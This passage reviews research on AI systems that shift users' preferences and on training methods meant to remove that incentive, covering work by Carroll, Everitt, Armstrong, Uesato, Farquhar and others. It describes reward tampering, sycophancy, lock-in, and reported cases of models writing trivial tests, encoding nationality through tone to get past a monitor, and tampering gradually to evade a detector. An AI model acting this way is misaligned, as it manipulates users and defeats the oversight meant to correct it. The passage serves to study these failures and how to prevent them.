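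The scores alone may not be enough to decide which preferences to serve. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would make her energetic. The tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. The energetic Diana scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants nudges even for times when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's example. Many people would side with the natural Bob but with the energetic Diana, and no rule based only on the mathematical structure can do both.

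One could reply that the model omits whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model being incomplete, but they doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact in practice. The example does not rule out a richer model that distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. It also isn't obvious that the trainer should nudge Diana, since she may have good reason to want an evening on the couch.

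### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the table, rₜ(θ) is the score that version θ of the person gives step t, θₜ is the person's state at that step, and Pₜ(θ) is the probability they would be in state θ at step t if the system had done nothing. Sums run over all H steps, and the learner maximises their expected value. The last two columns apply each objective to Bob over five steps, starting from his natural state.

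| Objective | What the learner maximises | Always do nothing | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | 50 | 300 |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θ_H), where θ_H is the state after the last step | 50 | 500 |
| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | 50 | −500 |
| Natural-shift | Σ Σ Pₜ(θ)·rₜ(θ), over steps and states | 50 | −500 |
| Constrained real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the person's natural evolution unchanged | 50 | Ruled out |
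| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ) for the current step alone | 10 at the first step | −100 at the first step |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ\*), for one chosen state θ\* | 50 if θ\* is natural, −500 if influenced | −500 if θ\* is natural, 500 if influenced |
| ParetoUD | No total; the policy must pass two tests | Passes | Fails |

The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Training a recommender on clicks, or a chatbot on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every message, would resemble using this objective. Bob's example shows what can go wrong, and Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in a cooking game. A robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. Each dish needs three onions, so a player who enjoys handling onions can get more enjoyment from each dish. The robot therefore has an incentive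 to block the plates until the player starts handling onions and comes to enjoy it.

Final reward uses the person's preferences at the end of the interaction, since people often understand what they wanted only afterwards. A single rating at the end of a conversation would work this way, and so does standard RLHF if the rater's opinion forms while reading the answer. However, the system can influence the preferences by which it will be judged. Even with only one step, showing Bob the content earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10, because the content changes Bob's preferences before he evaluates it.

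Natural-shift reward accounts for the ways people change without a machine's influence. It judges the system's actions by the preferences people would have developed on their own, similar to one of the penalty terms in the 2022 recommender work by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. This fails with clickbait, because a reader who had seen only ordinary news would still be drawn to a misleading headline. The system therefore serves clickbait at every step, regardless of the actual reader's growing disillusionment. The objective also does not reward the system for helping people develop in ways they would not have managed alone.

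The constrained objective, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, prohibits the learner from influencing the person's preferences. Within that limit, the learner can safely maximise real-time reward. In most of their examples, however, the only policy that meets this constraint is to do nothing. A tutor or therapy chatbot could not do its job under this rule, because people use such systems in order to change.

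Myopic reward, which has the learner maximize only the immediate reward, is meant to remove its incentive to change people. Recommenders that predict the next click work similarly, as does RLHF if each complete answer counts as one step. A myopic learner doesn't change Bob while he has his natural preferences, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, showing him more conspiracy content scores best at every step and keeps him one. A myopic learner also shows people clickbait.

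A privileged objective uses one version of the person whose judgement the designer trusts. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Methods that correct feedback for cognitive biases have a similar aim. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either approach can recover a person's "true" reward function, if there is one. No general method can separate biases from preferences using behaviour alone, and nobody can put a real person into an ideal state of mind and ask what they want. Choosing θ\* is therefore a moral decision, and in Bob's case it alone determines the outcome.

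These matches between training methods and objectives rest on strong assumptions, such as the system being able to tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes. In practice, a reward model pools ratings from many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the result is closest to a privileged objective, based on a blend of opinions that no single person holds and no designer deliberately chose.

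### The poet and the problem of lock-in

Optimizing initial reward is appealing because a learner rewarded only for satisfying the person's original preferences should gain nothing by changing those preferences later. One way to do this is to learn a user's reward model once and then train a policy on it with RL.

The natural Bob is safe under this objective, but a Bob who starts out as a conspiracy theorist is not. The system shows him the content at every step, and if he recovers by chance, it converts him back, because the Bob it serves would want that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically retraining the reward model may not help, since a Bob whom the system has kept as a believer will ask for more of the same content.

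Lock-in can also prevent harmless changes. In the cooking game, a robot that serves the player's initial taste for delivering dishes would gain by stopping them from ever picking up an onion, because they might discover that they like it. This is true even when picking up an onion would improve the team's score. A therapy chatbot trained on what a client first wanted to hear could likewise keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the client would otherwise have come to question.

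In the more surprising failure, a system can serve people's initial preferences while driving them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then find that he hates being a poet.

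Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ambitious Derek scores each step of encouragement at 10 and the poet Derek scores it at −10, while both score a step without it at 0. Over ten steps of constant encouragement, initial reward comes to 100. If Derek instead scores each step as he lives through it, the total is 10 − 90 = −80, because he is the poet for the last nine steps. Under initial reward, the system keeps Derek's original ambition as its goal, even though pursuing it has produced a man who no longer shares it. Lowering the poet's score for encouragement would widen the gap between the two totals without limit.

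Several other objectives also push Derek into poetry. Natural-shift reward does so because he would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so it scores every step by his ambitious preferences. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him until the second-to-last step and then stops. He gives up poetry, becomes ambitious again, and approves in retrospect of nine steps that he hated at the time. Real-time reward, which failed Bob, leaves Derek alone if there are enough steps for his unhappiness to outweigh the first score.

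Carroll and colleagues consider leaving Derek alone the acceptable outcome, though they admit that readers may disagree. Someone who cares more about having written good poems than about being content could reasonably complain about an assistant that never encouraged them to write.

### Changes that every version would accept

ParetoUD is an attempt by Carroll and colleagues to allow beneficial influence without deciding which version of a person is right. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. The procedure is:

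1. List every cognitive state θ the person could reach.
2. For each θ, work out the expected total EU(π; θ) that this version would give to policy π if it scored every step. Do the same for the inaction policy π₀.
3. Keep π only if EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ, so that no version would rather the system had done nothing.
4. Among the policies that remain, reject any that another one improves on for at least one version without being worse for any. This is the test of Pareto efficiency, a standard idea in economics.

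Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, shows how it works. The AI system can encourage either career or do nothing. With some invented scores:

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The case is normatively ambiguous, because the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best. But all three versions prefer either career to staying stuck, so both kinds of encouragement pass step 3. Neither is better for one version without being worse for another, so both pass step 4 and the system may choose either. The procedure never adds one version's scores to another's, so the answer would be the same if the cook used a scale of 0 to 1,000.

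The drawback is that any single version can veto a policy. The natural Bob loses 110 points whenever the system shows him conspiracy content, so only inaction passes. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her. As a system becomes able to bring about more cognitive states, the list in step 1 grows, and more versions can veto. Carroll and colleagues say that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

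Step 3 guarantees only that no version of the person does worse than under inaction, and inaction can be bad for some versions. The influenced Bob, for example, gives inaction a score of −100 per step and has no way to object.

The procedure can also permit influence that looks harmful. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original standard, his score rises from −1 to 0. But the anxious Charlie scores his new situation at −5, since he worries constantly and still misses his target. ParetoUD still allows this influence because each version of Charlie prefers two units to one when his level of anxiety is held fixed. The comparison therefore leaves out the harm of becoming anxious.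 Carroll and colleagues class this result as hard to assess.

### Choosing for a self that will change

Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests expressed a preference about which of her preferences should count. The DR-MDP can represent such meta-preferences only indirectly, through the scores people give to actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people also score the change from one cognitive state to another. The tired Diana could then say that she dislikes being nudged but would like to become energetic, while the natural Bob could object to being converted at all. This would separate the two cases but would not end the disagreement, because the converted Bob may be grateful to the system for converting him.

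Another answer is to look at how a change came about. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on the problem of legitimate value change, which is to determine which changes in a person's values are legitimate. A DR-MDP includes the probability of a change of mind but doesn't record whether it resulted from exercise, a good argument or a lie. If legitimacy depends on such causes, a designer needs to represent them in the model, because scoring the end result differently can't replace that information.

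Philosophers have also asked how people should choose for themselves when they expect to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes Richard Pettigrew's 2019 answer, which he calls the Aggregate Utility Solution: a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves.

The better policy depends on how the two Bobs are weighted. Let w be the weight on the influenced Bob and 1 − w the weight on the natural one. Each step of doing nothing is worth 10 − 110w, and each step of showing the content is worth −100 + 200w. Showing the content is better once w exceeds about 0.35, so equal weights would favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system's behaviour also determines whether the influenced Bob will ever exist. If only actual future selves get a weight, a system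 could increase support for its policy by creating a self who prefers it.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Someone who has not yet had such an experience may be unable to judge it well. This weakens the case for initial reward, because the early self's scores for a later life may be little more than guesses. But this does not mean the later self should always decide, since people who come to believe a conspiracy theory can also feel that they have discovered an important truth.

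Carroll and colleagues conclude from these disputes that an AI system might make acceptable trade-offs even if nobody can define the optimal one. People help friends who are changing, generally in ways they find acceptable, without a theory of which self has authority. Societies likewise hold elections even though mathematicians have proved that no method of combining votes has every desirable property.

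This is a good reason not to wait for philosophers to agree, but it is less reassuring about systems trained by RL. The failures in Bob's and Derek's cases come from searching through thousands of ways of changing someone to find the one with the highest score, which a friend does not do. A trade-off that works in ordinary friendships might need firm limits before a learner could safely optimise it.

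### Setting limits on how preferences change

Some researchers have begun to propose such limits. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction, and regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. They want designers to govern the whole path, or trajectory, of a person's preferences.

They begin from psychological research suggesting that preferences come in layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Alice's craving for a burger and her commitment to her health can exist at the same time. Their model also keeps beliefs separate from preferences, and the system's actions separate from the design of its interface, which people control. The system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints:

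| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time, stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | The person's regret, judged from their final preferences, stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference are not expected to grow |
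| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open |

The constraints handle Bob and Diana better than any rule based on scores alone. Conspiracy content would probably make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so the epistemic integrity constraint rules it out, whereas a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any false beliefs. Reflective endorsement does not protect Bob, because it is judged by his final preferences, and the converted Bob has no regrets. His protection therefore depends on the developer's ability to recognise factual errors, and a system that changed his tastes without misinforming him could still satisfy the constraints.

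The formula for bounded influence also needs work. Let Δ(t) be the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline at time t. Kanwal and Tran require

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t.

The limit δ is meant to control how fast preferences change, but as written it controls how far they can ever be from the baseline. The budget B creates another problem because a lasting change counts again at every step. A permanent shift of 0.1 uses up 3 units in 30 steps and 10 units in 100. Unless B grows with the length of the interaction, a system that taught someone to love music would eventually exceed B, however slowly it taught them.

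Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they do not specify how to measure the layers, where to set the limits or which baseline to use. They suggest that the baseline in education could be a human tutor. They also accept that comparison with no intervention is a poor standard for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. Their paper is a conceptual sketch without experiments, and its five constraints are moral choices that they want developers to make openly.

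### What happens when everyone has an assistant

A preference that an assistant locks in for one user may matter little to anyone else. But if most people have such assistants, a whole society's values could change more slowly. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study this possibility with a mathematical model.

Each simulated person has a list of 60 numbers, V, that represents their values. Their assistant has a model of those values, M, and E stands for the values best suited to current social conditions. Leaving aside random exploration and the influence of neighbours, each step changes them as follows:

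new V = V + α·(M − V) + w·(E − V)

new M = (1 − λ)·M + λ·V

People learn from their surroundings at rate w, the assistant updates its picture of them at rate λ, and it pulls them back towards that picture with strength α. The researchers call α "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant that closely reflects their values, and so are influenced by it. They acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α could be seen as a type of AI influence.

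If E moves at a steady speed v, people end up following it at a distance of

v·(α + λ) / (λ·w).

At the model's default values (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a speed of 0.002), the distance is 0.04 with no pull from the assistant. It doubles to 0.08 at α = 0.1 and reaches 0.2 at α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, a stronger pull always increases the total error of the person and the assistant.

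Users would get little warning, because the distance between a person's values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v/λ however strong the pull is. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it no longer seems to match them. At the default settings, they would keep using it 99.8 per cent of the time, even as both they and the assistant fell further behind. The researchers call this a trust trap and add that sycophancy would make it harder to escape by hiding the remaining mismatch.

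The simulations, with 1,000 people by default, also included sudden shocks to E. People took longer to recover when the assistant's pull was stronger, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, so that the assistant pulled hard towards an outdated picture. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as value lock-in, but in the simplified equations above it is a delay, because people always return to E eventually after a single shock. With the default values of λ and w, the remaining distance to E halves about every 14 steps without an assistant, 32 steps at α = 0.1 and 89 steps at α = 0.5. This lock-in is milder than Bob's, because his system would convert him again whenever he recovered.

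The delay can grow if social conditions themselves respond to what people value. Suppose outside forces such as new technology push E forward at speed v, while institutions pull it towards the population's average values at rate κ. The whole society then moves at

v / (1 + (κ/w)·(1 + α/λ)).

If κ equals w and λ is 0.1, society moves at half the speed of the outside forces when assistants exert no pull (α = 0), at a third of their speed when α = 0.1, and at a sixth when α = 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation because people hold back their institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

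Another result concerns connected groups whose different circumstances call for different values. If people are influenced much more by their neighbours than by their own experience, everyone converges on the overall average, which may suit nobody. The assistants don't cause this, because in a stable environment their picture of each person eventually becomes accurate and their influence drops out of the equations.

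These are properties of a model, not findings about real users. The main theorem follows fairly directly from the model's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues define a person's utility by how close their values are to E, so anything that slows their movement towards E is harmful by definition. If social norms moved towards cruelty, an assistant that held people to their old values would count as harmful in the model, though many people would welcome it. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescription and that resisting a social change can sometimes be a moral necessity.

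They attribute their result to ignoring Pettigrew's advice, since an assistant that learns only from past behaviour gives no weight to the person's future selves. They propose weakening the pull whenever the person's values are far from E, while updating the assistant's picture of the person faster. In simulation, this lets people adapt after a shock. But the assistant can follow the rule only if it can measure the distance between V and E, so its developer would first have to decide which values suit the user's circumstances.

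## Can the training method take away the reason to change people?

An assistant that serves Alice's preferences can still earn more reward by changing them so that she wants what is easy to provide. Researchers have proposed several training methods to remove this incentive, each of which cuts a different link between the system's action, its effect on the person and the reward that follows. The methods don't require the developer to say which preferences are good, but each assumes something about people or evaluators that may not be true. The papers proposing the methods report tests in simulated worlds and on language models, not on people.

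### Scoring plans by today's preferences

A system gains nothing by changing Alice's mind if it judges next month's dinners by what she wants today. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation, and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the system chooses the plan with the highest total of

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …,

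where θₖ is the reward function in force at step k. Soothing Alice's worries may make her enjoy salty dinners next month, but her present preferences give those dinners a low score, so the soothing earns nothing.

At the next step, the system plans again with whatever preferences Alice has by then. Its behaviour therefore depends on what it assumes about its own later decisions. If it takes into account that it would serve different dinners to a changed Alice, it does better by today's preferences when she never changes, so it has a reason to hide an article that might change her mind. If it plans as though all its later decisions will follow today's preferences, it gains nothing by changing her or by keeping her the same.

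Everitt and colleagues worked out the best policy for each version in a small grid world, where a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain other squares reverses the reward for rocks or diamonds. An ordinary RL learner changes the reward function so that both are rewarded, then collects both. The version that anticipates its later decisions avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The version that ignores them does not avoid the user or tamper with the rewards, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

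This guarantee requires the reward function to be "private", meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world. A person's preferences usually don't meet this condition, though a line of code may. Alice's tastes, for example, affect what she buys. An assistant that scores dinners by her current tastes might still gain by changing them, if she would then buy more food and it could cook better dinners. Everitt and colleagues expect that many real settings will not fully satisfy their assumptions, and recommend checking the assumptions case by case.

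### Learning processes that a system can rig

A system often acts while it is still learning what someone wants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as their goal. Becoming a banker then brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings 1.

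Suppose the mother would say banking and the father medicine, and the child knows this. By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. Let e(h) be the average reward function that the process assigns after a history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π)·e(h), summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy π.

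If each parent is equally likely to say banking or medicine, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because asking either one gives a 50 per cent chance of banking. But when the parents disagree, the child still determines the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the learner's control determine the reward function, and the learner's actions only reveal it. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree.

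The weaker condition can allow serious manipulation. Suppose a chess program will play White or Black depending on a coin toss, and earns a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule and earn the reward for losing instead. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will be rewarded for a White victory, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to reverse the rule.

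Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with Q-learning on a small grid. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, the father stood closer than the mother, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary learner with a "counterfactual" one, which pursues the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case walking straight to the mother.

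| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Visits the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
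| Same answer from both, each equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary learner gets more reward by not asking. Until it asks, the process gives both careers equal weight, so the money is worth 5, half of its full reward of 10. Asking would establish that only the doctor's reward of 1 is available. In the first row, the learner makes a detour to hear an answer it could already predict, even though this lowers its reward under both goals.

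The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, Alice's assistant might pursue the preferences she would have reported if it had never spoken to her. This is close to the natural-shift objective, under which a system serves clickbait to a reader who has grown disillusioned with it. Removing the system's influence over its goal therefore does not guarantee a good goal. Everitt and colleagues note that such a system may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it under the default policy. The system can also still gain from information, so it might interrogate someone forcefully to learn their preferences faster.

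Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, designers would have to settle in advance exactly what counts as evidence of someone's wishes. This doesn't suit companies that keep retraining chatbots on new feedback and changing how they use that feedback.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

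Flattery pays when it raises the score that the flattering answer itself receives. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by separating what the system does from what the person evaluates. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The policy picks an action to take and, independently, an action to ask about.
2. The system takes the one and asks a person how good the other would be, including its long-term consequences.
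3. Training uses the answer to adjust only the probability of the action the system asked about, and counts no later reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a useful answer deserves 5 and a flattering one 2, and that being flattered adds 10 to whatever score the person gives next. Ordinary training compares a score of 5 for the useful answer with 12 for the flattering one. Decoupled approval gives these scores:

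| Answer the system asks about | Score after a useful answer | Score after flattery | Average if both are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Flattering | 2 | 12 | 7 |

Flattery still inflates the scores, but by the same amount for both answers. The useful answer keeps its true lead of 3 points, so training favours it.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. Uesato and colleagues accept that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own feedback. If flattery adds 10 only to the scores of flattering answers, those answers average 2 + 10p, where p is the share of flattering answers the system gives. Training then favours flattery once p exceeds 0.3, so the method would reduce flattery in a system that rarely flatters but increase it in one that already flatters often.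 A preference shift is likely to have this uneven effect, because someone who has come to enjoy flattery will give higher scores to flattering answers but not to others.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the system collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the system's feedback, so the system can tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks. A neural network trained on the true reward took the place of a human judge.

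| Training | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the blocks cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6 per cent of episodes involve accidental bumps. Most of the improvement came from one-step approval, which stopped the learners from setting up later chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced the tampering that still happened when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

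People find it harder to judge an action the system has not taken because, as Uesato and colleagues note, they have to imagine what would have followed. With a chatbot, the user also has to read an answer to rate it, and reading it may be enough to influence them. Someone else could rate the unused answers, but they would know less about what the user needs.

### Leaving the person out of the path to reward

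A more general method works directly on the causal influence diagram. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A part is delicate if designers would struggle to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. The paper gives political beliefs as an example.

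In the meal assistant's diagram, S could be the food in the kitchen and Z could be Alice's opinions about salt. Arrows run from tonight's suggestion to both. Both lead to tomorrow's score, and each can affect the other. The method deletes the arrows into her opinions from the suggestion and from the food. It then fills in her opinions as they would have developed after some default action ā. The system chooses the action a with the highest expected value of

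U(a, Z(ā)),

which is the return if a has its usual effect on the food while Alice's opinions develop as they would after ā. The only remaining paths from suggestion to reward run through the food. The system loses nothing if her opinions change, but it can't gain by changing them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and collects 10. They treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as though the person stays on the path. Pushing then has no value, so the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short route, because it responds to changes that have already happened.

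They show that several earlier methods are special cases that differ in how they fill in Z. Current-reward-function optimisation holds Z fixed, and the counterfactual method predicts it from a default policy. Decoupled approval uses the system's own policy, but with an independently chosen action.

No experiment can measure the quantity this method maximises over more than one step, because Alice's kitchen would have to respond to the suggestion while her opinions developed as if the assistant had never made it. Developers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect. They also need a way to observe her opinions, and they must make a moral decision about which parts of a person count as delicate.

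### One step at a time with a far-sighted judge

Training on a short horizon removes any gain from changing people for later benefit, but it can also prevent a system from learning useful long-term plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training counts only the reward for the current step, which has two parts:

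reward = immediate reward + an overseer's forecast of how much this step will help later.

The overseer could be a person, a model trained on human judgements or another AI system. The system being trained can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step hacking, where several actions earn it together. They prove that a MONA system has a control incentive on the current state and reward but not on later ones. The system could still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good.

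The researchers tested MONA on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed those tests. An automatic evaluator checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write trivial tests, and its programs passed them but did badly on a better set. With MONA, the programs earned less reward in training but did better on that set. The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they believe this subtly affected its learning.

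In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and cast doubt on those of an English teacher with identical figures. Changing only the nationality on the forms made its decisions much less accurate. With MONA, nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

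Both tasks had only two steps and used software as the evaluator. The results show that MONA can stop a language model from shaping the evidence or criteria its later steps depend on, but they provide no evidence about human preferences, which might take many conversations to change.

The overseer's forecast must not depend on what happens after the step. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The model learned to sway the copy with its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. This rules out replacing an overseer's forecasts with results, the obvious way to improve them.

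MONA cannot prevent sycophancy when a single flattering answer is enough to win approval. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the system's advice before they rate the advice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes can encourage multi-step hacking, and prefer to help evaluators in other ways. A chatbot developer may have to weigh the risk that evaluators who never see results will reward flattery against the risk that a system will learn to exploit ratings based on results.

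MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, such as the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game, which baffled experts. Because of this drawback, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring first.

### Why detection may not be enough

Monitoring can fail if developers also use the monitor in training. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that stopped 98 per cent of episodes when they tested it on a learner that tampered. They then trained a new learner with a penalty based on the detector, and it learned to move each block a little at a time. The new learner tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent the detector did not stop it. Williams and colleagues saw a similar result in their booking experiment, where filtering out false claims led a chatbot to discourage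 people from booking.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises this problem in its research agenda. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that some ways of supervising a model's process make its reward hacking harder to spot. AISI asks whether developers who fix each exploit they notice are left with the ones they can't see. It also calls for deliberately flawed models that researchers can use to test remedies.

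AISI's proposed work on reward models concerns judges who see only part of an output or lack the time to check it. The agenda does not separately list the problem of systems that change what their judges want. Researchers could apply its proposal for flawed models to this problem too, by training a model to shift the preferences of simulated users and then checking which training methods remove the behaviour and which only hide it.

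### Is the user part of the reward function?

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that several of these remedies do not work for recommenders because they address a different kind of tampering. In the problem Everitt and colleagues describe, the reward function has a correct setting that the system's actions do not affect, and the system tampers with its own copy of that setting. In a news recommender, the designers fix the reward function, for example by making every click worth 1. The user's interests determine what happens after each recommendation, so they belong to the transition function. A recommender that changes those interests changes how its environment responds without changing the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this transition tampering.

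The difference matters because the counterfactual method, and the version of current-reward-function optimisation that anticipates later decisions, assume that the hidden setting does not affect the next state. So does direct learning, which treats feedback only as evidence of the user's true reward function. A recommender violates this assumption because the user's interests affect the next click, which becomes part of the next state. Deleting the clicks from the state would satisfy the assumption, but the recommender could no longer learn what works.

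Kasirzadeh and Evans think one remedy could work for recommenders in principle. A developer could model the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that the model predicts, as *Agent Incentives* proposes. The recommender would then get no reward for changing the real user. But the model would have to be very detailed, and developers would have to update it when the user's interests change naturally. If someone becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender, a recommender trained on an outdated model won't show them political articles. If developers update the model from the user's clicks, it may include interests that the recommender created. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that there is no "quick fix".

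One reply is that designers choose what belongs to the reward function and what belongs to the environment. If a recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks, its reward function contains the user's preferences, or at least a model of them. The argument is therefore strongest against recommenders that are rewarded for real clicks. Companies usually build this kind, and it is the kind Kasirzadeh and Evans set out to analyse.

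Path-specific objectives also avoid much of the objection. They allow delicate state to affect both reward and transitions, and remove the system's influence on that state in either case. Measurement remains a problem, because the two students who clicked on the same articles for different reasons look identical in the records. A developer would therefore struggle to predict how either student's interests would have developed without the recommender.

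The distinction matters less under MONA, because a system that gets no reward from later steps gains nothing by changing the user in either role. However, someone would have to forecast the long-term value of each recommendation without using later clicks, and platforms would lose much of what they want from RL.

Both kinds of tampering are possible with a chatbot because its user supplies the reward and is also part of the environment. If a developer protected only the ratings, the chatbot would still have an incentive to steer the rest of the conversation.

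### Changing people without an incentive to do so

Even when a method works as intended, it removes only the reward for changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust. The system could therefore gain by keeping users but not by changing their interests. Over 100 runs, interests still drifted, but more slowly than under the original training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Training took less than 15 per cent longer.

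But the simulated users' interests still drifted. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often. A recommender that gives people what they already like will have this effect whether or not training rewards the change.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable, since most people can think critically when others try to influence them. But the articles that someone finds most interesting today might also be the ones that would radicalise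 them. In that case, a recommender seeking only today's clicks would still choose those articles.

A single answer can do similar damage. A chatbot trained on ratings of individual answers would get no reward from what its users did afterwards, but it could still learn to give the approving replies that made participants in Cheng and colleagues' study less willing to repair a relationship.

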